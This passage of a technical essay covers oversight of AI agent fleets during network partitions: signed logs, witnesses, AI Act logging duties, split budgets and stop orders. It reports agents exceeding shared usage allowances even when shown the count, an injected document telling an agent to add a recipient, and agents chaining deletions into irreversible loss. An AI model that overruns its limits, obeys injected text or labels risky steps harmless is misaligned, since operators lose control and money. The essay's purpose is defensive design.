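The broker in *Names Are Not Objects* gives the caller a receipt containing the hash and signature of each record. If even one caller at B still has a receipt that conflicts with the rewritten chain, the auditor can use it to expose the forgery. *AEP* classifies two conflicting signed records at the same position as verifiable misbehaviour, for which the signer may be blacklisted.

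*CATP* shows that such checks can work offline. The verifier needs the receipt, the exported entry, the action, the signer's 113-byte public key and, for a check against the policy, evidence of that policy. Issuing a receipt took a median of 184 milliseconds, partly because the program verifies the chain again each time. At that speed, the program can issue about five receipts a second if it issues them one at a time. B's agents make 40 calls a second, so the operator would have to issue receipts in parallel or only for important calls.

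The log can also send its head to witnesses, which are machines under someone else's control that sign or store it. A witness needs only the hash. This is useful because a complete log may contain personal data and is itself a valuable target, as Surapani and colleagues point out. Witnesses outside B protect best against an intruder who controls the site, but a partition cuts them off. The log can still reach witnesses inside B during a partition, and if they have separate administrators, the intruder has to compromise several machines.

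The services that agents call can also keep independent records of those calls. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which a service signs a receipt for each call, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The agent and its operator never hold the service's key, so they cannot forge a receipt. If agent 52's payment service used Sello, the intruder could rewrite B's log but not the service's receipts.

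If the public log is outside B, a partition forces the service to hold its receipts until the link returns. Sello compares the time of a key's revocation with the time the public log accepted the receipt, and ignores the time the service wrote in it, so that a thief with a stolen service key can't backdate receipts. If someone revoked the payment service's key at 12:05, an honest receipt from 12:03 that reached the public log at 12:10 would presumably look like a forgery.

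Figuera also acknowledges that an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, that services could collude with the operator, and that services currently have little reason to issue receipts. The last problem may be the hardest for a fleet operator, who can require receipts in a supplier's contract but not from every website an agent visits.

Trusted hardware at the site, such as a secure chip, can guard the signing key and keep a counter that only goes up, so even B's administrator cannot sign a second entry with the same number. This would stop the intruder from rewriting the last eight minutes of the log, but it wouldn't help A read them, and the intruder could still destroy the machine.

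The chip may also have flaws. *Pirateship* (2026) is a design for append-only ledgers on hardware that is only "mostly" trusted. It tracks which entries have a commit certificate and which have an audit certificate. Each certificate needs votes from a quorum, a required number of machines, so a site that cannot reach enough of them gets no new certificates until the link returns.

### One server, two histories

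The owner of a log server can also deceive its readers by showing them different histories. For example, the owner might show the auditor a history without agent 52's second payment and show the operator the real one. Both versions can have valid hashes and signatures.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, has to guard against this. Its logs let a website's owner discover certificates that an authority issued for the site by mistake or through fraud. Each log is a Merkle tree. The server hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash, the root, remains. It signs the root together with the number of entries. With a few hashes it can then prove that an entry is in the tree (15 hashes are enough for 24,000 entries), or that a newer tree contains all of an older one and only adds to it.

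These proofs do not expose a server that keeps two trees and always answers a given reader from the same one. To detect this, readers have to compare the roots they received, a practice called gossip. If two signed roots cover the same number of entries but differ, anyone can use them to prove the deception. If one tree is larger, the readers can ask the server for proof that it extends the other, which the server cannot supply.

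SUNDR, a file system that Jinyuan Li and colleagues presented in 2004, makes the deception harder to maintain. Its users store files on a server they don't trust. With every operation, a user signs a statement of the latest operation they have seen from each of the others. If the server hides one of Ann's operations from Bob, the statements they sign afterwards conflict. Once the server has split their histories in this way, it can never show either of them a later operation by the other without being detected. Li and colleagues call this guarantee fork consistency.

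In a fleet log with this property, a server that hid agent 52's second payment from the auditor would also have to hide everything that agent did later, and everything other agents did after seeing the payment. The auditor would stop receiving many of site B's entries, as in a partition. A real partition eventually ends and the histories merge, but the server would have to keep hiding these entries forever. The auditor could detect this by telephoning site B and comparing the latest entries.

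The CAP theorem does not model this kind of dishonesty, which can happen even on a perfect network. A partition can help the deceiver, because readers who cannot reach one another cannot compare the logs they were shown. It can also make two honest sites hold different logs for a while, so a difference alone does not prove fraud.

Witnesses can prevent conflicting histories instead of exposing them later. Figuera traces this idea to CoSi, a 2016 protocol in which a varied group of witnesses must approve a statement before any client accepts it. With five witnesses, readers might require three signatures on each root. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness refuses to do.

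This protection makes the log vulnerable to partitions again. If three of the witnesses are at A and two are at B, a log server at B cannot get an acceptable root until the link returns. With gossip and fork consistency, a site can keep logging during the partition and detect any conflict afterwards.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires much less. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

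Two further articles set how long logs must be kept. Providers, which develop a system or market it as their own, must keep its automatic logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the organization's control, and other EU or national law can change the period.

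None of the three articles mentions a single order for log entries, a hash chain or immediate central access, so B could log locally during a partition and forward the entries later. Losing the entries would be harder to defend than forwarding them late. If B's disk failed while it held the only copy, the deployer would not have kept the logs for the required six months. Article 26 also requires deployers to report a serious incident immediately once they identify it. An operator at A can hardly identify an incident from entries that are still at B, but would have to act quickly after reading them.

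Under the EU's July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, these duties and the stop-button rule both start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

The amendment did not change the wording of the three articles. But it requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where certain articles, including 12 and 19 but not 26, may apply in a limited form because a product law already provides equivalent protection.

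It is still unclear how detailed a log has to be. Companies that follow an official harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures arise from delegation and oversight. Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. A fleet could therefore have the automatic log that Article 12 requires and still lack the entry that shows whether the stop order had reached B before agent 52 paid the second invoice.

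## Choosing consistency or availability for each type of action

In the two-site example so far, B's gateway either admits all 40 calls a second during a partition or refuses them all. Suppose 35 of the 40 only read documents stored at B, and the other five send, pay or delete something. If the gateway refused only those five, 21,000 of the 24,000 calls in a ten-minute partition would go ahead, and agents that had missed a stop order could do little harm with those reads.

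The proof of the CAP theorem concerns a single register, so the theorem allows an operator to give up availability for one piece of data and consistency for another.

### Five ways to divide a system

In their 2012 paper, Gilbert and Lynch describe five lines along which designers divide a system so that each part can make its own trade-off:

| Divide by | Gilbert and Lynch's example | In a fleet |
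|---|---|---|
| Data | A shopping cart may lose an update, but billing records may not | Cached manuals may be old, but the spending record may not |
| Operation | A query may return old data, but a purchase may not | Looking up an invoice is looser than paying it |
| Function | A strict lock service runs beside a fast naming service | A strict permission service runs beside a fast document search |
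| User | Craigslist could keep Californian ads on the west coast | Records of B's customers stay at B |
| Level | Smaller regions have better connections, so they can offer more | Staff at B can halt B's agents at once, but a fleet-wide order has to travel |

Gilbert and Lynch admit that a system divided this way may guarantee neither consistency nor availability as a whole. In the fleet, some answers at B would be out of date and some requests would get no answer. The operator could still make promises about particular actions, such as "no site ever spends more than its share", but could no longer describe the fleet as consistent or as always available. Gilbert and Lynch also say that what such divisions guarantee in general is an open question, since the answer depends on the application.

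Choices about the same data affect each other. If every gateway must always be able to read the stop order and every new order must be consistent, a write can't finish until it has reached every copy. Gilbert and Lynch note that one crashed server then blocks all writes. Adding strict operations to a loosely consistent store can also weaken the loose ones. If the operations are complex enough, no design can prevent replicas from sometimes disagreeing temporarily about the order in which they handled requests. It is therefore safer to keep strict and loose operations on separate data where possible.

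### How far out of date is acceptable

For some actions the best choice lies between the two extremes. Yu and Vahdat, in *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Consistency Model for Replicated Services*, present TACT, a toolkit that lets a designer set three limits for each unit of data:

- Numerical error is the total weight of the writes made elsewhere that a replica has not yet seen.
- Order error is the number of writes at a replica whose final position in the sequence is still unsettled.
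- Staleness is the age of the oldest write that the replica has not seen.

A replica processes a request locally if the request stays within the limits, and otherwise synchronizes with other replicas first. In tests on three applications, this approach handled up to ten times as many requests as strict consistency did.

One of the applications sells airline seats. If a site believes that 125 seats are free when only 100 are, a passenger who picks one at random has a one in five chance of choosing a taken seat. In general, if the site overstates the free seats by a fraction γ, the chance of a conflict is

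1 − 1/(1 + γ).

An airline's booking site can work with old data while a plane is mostly empty, because if two customers book the same seat, the airline can offer one of them another. The site can then tighten its limits on old data as the plane fills. An agent fleet could treat a daily email quota the same way, keeping an approximate count while most of the quota remains and an exact one near the limit.

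The kind of limit determines who waits during a partition. TACT enforces a limit on numerical error by pushing writes to other replicas, so a site that can't push has to delay its own writes. With a numerical limit of zero on the stop order, the operator's console at A would hang until A could reach B again. A staleness limit is better for a stop order because it makes the reader wait instead, much as a lease does. Changing a numerical limit also requires agreement among the replicas, so B can't loosen one after the link has failed.

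### Partition mode and recovery

Designers who plan for partitions usually have the site detect that it is cut off, switch to a restricted mode, and repair the damage when the link returns. Detection relies on a timeout, so A and B may switch at different times, and one may not detect the break at all.

To define the restricted mode, someone has to decide, for each operation and each rule it could break, whether the site should allow, refuse, delay or change the operation. For example, a cash machine that has lost its connection to the bank can still pay out up to a fixed amount, perhaps $200. Delay often works even better. A shop can accept an order while the connection is down and charge the card afterwards, and the customer hardly notices.

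When the link returns, the sites merge their records and look for broken rules. They need to check the sequence of payments as well as the final balances, because an account that fell below zero during the partition may be positive again by the end.

By then, some mistakes have already had effects outside the company. The usual remedy is a compensating action, such as a refund for a duplicate payment. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, warn that compensation can fail, cost money or repair only part of the damage. They treat it as a further action with its own permission and budget entry, so the fleet has still exceeded its limit even after a refund. If the refund comes after a stop order, a person should authorize it.

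Zhou and Zhang point out that a disclosure cannot be undone. An agent that emails a price list to a competitor can only send a second email asking the recipient to delete it. This is a reason to hold confidential emails during a partition, even if some payments are let through because they could be refunded.

Agents also make duplicates harder to find. An ordinary program that gets no reply repeats the request under the same identifier, so the service can recognize the repeat. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may instead make a new plan, splitting the request or switching to another tool. The recovery program therefore has to look for matching effects, such as two payments for one invoice, as well as matching identifiers.

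### Ten actions

A rough calculation helps to decide what B's gateway should do with an action while it is cut off. Let p be the chance that someone has withdrawn the authority for the action since B's last contact with A. Let P be the cost of a wrong permission and R the cost of a wrong refusal. Permitting the action costs pP on average and refusing it costs (1 − p)R, so B should permit it as long as

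p < R / (P + R).

If a wrong payment costs $500 and a late one costs $5, the threshold is about 1%. If operators withdraw authority at random, about once every 30 days, p reaches 1% after about seven hours without contact, and B could keep paying until then. For a deletion that would cost $1,000,000 if wrong and $1 if delayed, the threshold is one in a million, which p reaches in less than three seconds. B should hold that deletion as soon as the link fails.

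This calculation assumes that partitions and stop orders are unrelated. But an intruder at B may cut the link on purpose, in which case a stop order is most likely to be sent when it can't arrive. Averages are also a poor guide to a loss that would ruin the company. The costs in the next table are therefore more useful than any single formula.

| Action at B during a partition | Cost of a wrong permission | Cost of a wrong refusal | Choice | Mechanism |
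|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a cached document | The agent works from old text | Most work halts | Availability | Local copy with a maximum age |
| Send an email | Nobody can recall it | It arrives late | Consistency | Hold it, then check permission again before sending |
| Pay | Money goes out and may not come back | A late fee, or an unhappy supplier | Availability up to a limit | A share of the budget and a short lease |
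| Delete data | Permanent loss | The data stays a little longer | Consistency | Hide it now and erase it after the partition |
| Stop B's agents | Idle agents and unfinished jobs | Harmful work continues | Availability | Authorized staff at B can order it |
| Resume | Agents work against an order B has not seen | B stays idle | Consistency | Wait for every site that may have ordered a stop |
| Revoke a credential | A legitimate agent loses access | A thief keeps access | Availability | Refuse it at B at once and tell A later |
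| Grant a credential | Access for an agent that A has just barred | A new agent waits | Consistency | Only the issuer at A can sign |
| Append to the log | A superfluous entry | An action leaves no trace | Availability | Local log, copied to A later |
| Certify the log complete | An auditor relies on a record with gaps | The report is late | Consistency | A signed count from every site |

Stopping, revoking and appending can stay available because they are monotone. Resuming, granting and certifying are not monotone, because each depends on something not having happened at A. An agent that reads a cached document may get an out-of-date version, but in most cases the error does little harm.

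An operator would have to split several rows further. An alert to the engineer on duty at B should go out at once, whereas a contract for a customer can wait. Some deletions have a legal deadline, so keeping the data a little longer may become a serious problem in a long partition. Stopping an agent halfway through a database change is more disruptive than stopping one that is summarizing reports.

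### A $10,000 limit in two parts

Payments can have a mixed rule because money is easy to divide. If both sites could draw on the whole $10,000 while cut off from each other, they could together overspend it. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can prevent this if each site must be able to approve payments alone from money not assigned to either site.

The way out is to assign every dollar to one site in advance. With 60 agents at A and 40 at B, a natural split is $6,000 for A and $4,000 for B. On a day when nobody orders a stop, the partition might go like this:

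| Time | Event | A can spend | B can spend | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The link fails | $6,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| 12:03 | A pays $2,500 | $3,500 | $4,000 | $2,500 |
| 12:05 | B pays $3,400 | $3,500 | $600 | $5,900 |
| 12:08 | B refuses a $900 invoice | $3,500 | $600 | $5,900 |
| 12:10 | The link returns and A gives B $2,000 | $1,500 | $2,600 | $5,900 |
| 12:11 | B pays the $900 | $1,500 | $1,700 | $6,800 |

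The three amounts in each row add up to $10,000. At 12:08 the fleet still has $4,100, but B can't use A's part, so a supplier waits three minutes. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) builds this bookkeeping into a conflict-free replicated data type called the Bounded Counter. A site may spend what it started with, plus what other sites have given it, minus what it has given away or already spent. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018), which uses the counter for a health system's budget, calls the result "mostly" available because a site that has run out is an exception.

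If A transfers $2,000 to B just as the link fails, A has already deducted the money, but B may not have received it. Neither is allowed to spend it until they reconnect and settle who owns it. A can't take it back after a timeout, because B may have received the message and spent the money.

Similarly, suppose B has $1,000 left and pays $900 but receives no confirmation. If B restores the $900 to its budget after a minute and pays another $900 invoice, both payments may go through, and B will have overspent by $800. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the amount reserved until the service confirms either that the payment went through or that it never will. If the service never confirms either, the operator has to write off that part of the budget, which is wasteful but prevents a slow reply from raising the fixed limit.

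The split also limits the loss from a missed stop order. If A orders a stop at 12:01 and B misses the order, B may keep paying, but never more than its remaining share. An operator who fears a $4,000 loss can give B a smaller share.

The main drawback is that shares can go unused. *Agent Contracts* (2026) suggests holding back a reserve, typically 10–15%, and returning unused money to a common pool. Here a 10% reserve would leave $5,400 for A, $3,600 for B and $1,000 in the pool. But the pool has to be held somewhere, and if A holds it, B can't draw on it during a partition. A reserve therefore helps with uneven demand mainly while the network is working.

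It also matters whether the agents or the harness enforces a usage limit. In an experiment reported in *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), a planner, an executor and a verifier shared an allowance of 20 command runs on a task from TeamBench, a benchmark for teams of agents. They exceeded the allowance in all five trials, typically by a factor of about three. When Heng showed them the running count, they still exceeded it in four out of five. When the harness refused the 21st run, every trial ended at exactly 20. Five trials are few, but no link had failed, so the agents that were shown the count ignored it. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 incidents in which language-model agents ran over their budgets.

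Dividing a limit among sub-agents raises the same problem within one site. *Concordat* (2026), software for structuring agents' work, subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's budget. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent could increase its own budget by assigning one to a sub-agent. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that a limit can hold within one task however many agents share it, but ten tasks that each stay within their limit could still spend $100,000 in total. The operator needs a further limit across all the tasks the agents do for the same person or company.

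### When one action depends on another

An agent often cannot perform one action without others, although each action has had its own row so far. This leads to several objections to choosing consistency or availability separately for each action.

If company policy requires every payment to appear in the log at A before the money goes out, B can't spend its $4,000 during a partition. An action is only as available as the least available thing it waits for. An entry in B's own log is usually enough, and if a payment is so large that this seems reckless, B should probably hold it during the partition anyway. Someone has to list these dependencies before the link fails, because the table of actions doesn't show them.

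Assigning data to one site has a similar limit. If A looks after one customer's record and B another's, each can change its own during a partition. But *Complete CALM* points out that a transaction touching both records needs agreement, since A and B could otherwise put the same two transactions in opposite orders. Assigning data this way therefore works best when few actions involve more than one site. The paper also states that if two stages of a process each pass the paper's test for working without coordination, the combined process passes too.

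A payment can also rely on outdated information even if the budget is exact. At 12:05 B's gateway has the correct figure for how much B may spend, but no record that A withdrew the agent's permission at 12:01. The agent may also have taken the supplier's bank details from a cached document. Reading that document was a loose operation because an old copy seemed harmless, but an outdated account number could send $3,400 to the wrong account.

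Heng's answer is to record the version of everything a proposed action relied on, and to check in the same step as the action that none of it has changed. This includes whatever influenced the model earlier in its work, such as a price it read five turns before, and that is the hard part to record. On a working network, the check would catch the old account number. During a partition B can't check anything that A holds, so it has to hold the payment or accept a limited loss. It would be sensible to let B pay only suppliers whose details have not changed for a month, and leave new ones for later. (A fraudster could still have changed the details at A minutes earlier, but a new account is the more likely trick.)

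Steps that look harmless can together cause an irreversible loss. Suppose sites A and B each have one copy of a customer archive. During the partition, an agent at each site deletes the local copy to save space because the other site has one. Either deletion alone would have been recoverable. Within one site, an agent might remove a folder from the backup schedule, wait for the old backups to expire and then delete what it considers a temporary copy.

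Some gateways examine the history of calls as well as the latest one. Zhou and Zhang describe several and note that they can enforce rules only on what the monitor observes. B's monitor would therefore miss the deletion at A. Checking steps in pairs or small groups can also miss conflicts. Heng proves that for any group size, there are sets of constraints in which every group of that size is compatible but the whole set is not.

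A better defence is to make sure the archive survives both deletions, even if they cause some inconvenience. The operator can make A the only site that may delete the last copy of anything, or keep backups, which no agent can alter or delete, for 30 days. Neither measure helps with disclosures, which is one more reason to be strict about anything that leaves the company.

The rules that sort actions into strict and loose are also shared data. If the security team at A decides at 12:02 that agents may no longer email outside addresses, B's gateway applies the old rule until 12:10. Adding a rule about how to update rules may not fix this, because B could have an old copy of that rule too.

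The regress has to end in something that nobody changes during normal operation. Every gateway could have a built-in instruction to hold any action it has no current rule for, and each rule could expire after a set time. B would then become stricter during a long partition as its rules expired. Staff at B may tighten a rule alone, but they must wait for A before loosening one, for the same reason that resuming is harder than stopping.

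Rules can also become outdated when the network is working perfectly. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. A gateway that sorts actions by tool name would still classify it as harmless. The operator can tie each rule to a particular version of the tool and hold calls to any new version until someone has reviewed it. This protection is weaker for services run by other companies, because those services may change without notice.

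These replies reduce the number of actions that can safely stay available, but choosing separately for each type of action is still useful. Most of the 35 reads a second at B lead to a draft or summary that nobody will act on for hours. The dependencies matter when such a draft leads to a payment, an email or a deletion, and the gateway can apply the strict rule at that point.

### Who sorts the actions

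The people accountable for the losses should make these choices before a partition occurs. That probably means the finance department for payments, the security team for credentials, and whoever is responsible for customer records for deletions. Engineers can tell them how much idle time each choice would cause and which actions depend on others. The operator should also name someone at B who may release held actions during a partition, within a fixed limit, because an approver at A can't reach B then.

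The agent should not choose between consistency and availability for its own actions. An agent trying to finish its task has an incentive to call a risky step harmless, and someone else's text can persuade it to. The drawback is that the agent knows the task and may be able to tell a lunch invitation from a contract, while a fixed rule would treat both simply as emails. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a directory correctly identifies Alice as the recipient the user approved, and a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob. The agent can use the directory to find Alice's address, but it has no authority to add Bob, either on its own judgment or on the document's instruction.

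A more capable model would not solve the problem, because the information it needs is at the other site. Heng gave a model 40 tasks in which teams had changed, reversed and restored a shared setting, and asked for the current value. The model solved all 40 when it could see the last event, but only 12 to 17 when it could not, about as many as by guessing. Reasoning for longer, consulting reviewers or taking a vote did not raise the score above that range. An agent at B is in the same position when it tries to infer whether A has ordered a stop.

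Several designs therefore separate the request from the decision. In *Concordat*, a model can request human approval, but only an approver that the application supplies can grant it. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, agents propose payments but can't create budget or refund it to themselves. The same division works for sorting actions. The agent supplies the recipient, amount and purpose, and the gateway verifies what it can and applies the operator's rule. The agent can still request stricter treatment than the rule requires, for instance by holding a questionable email, since this usually causes only a delay.
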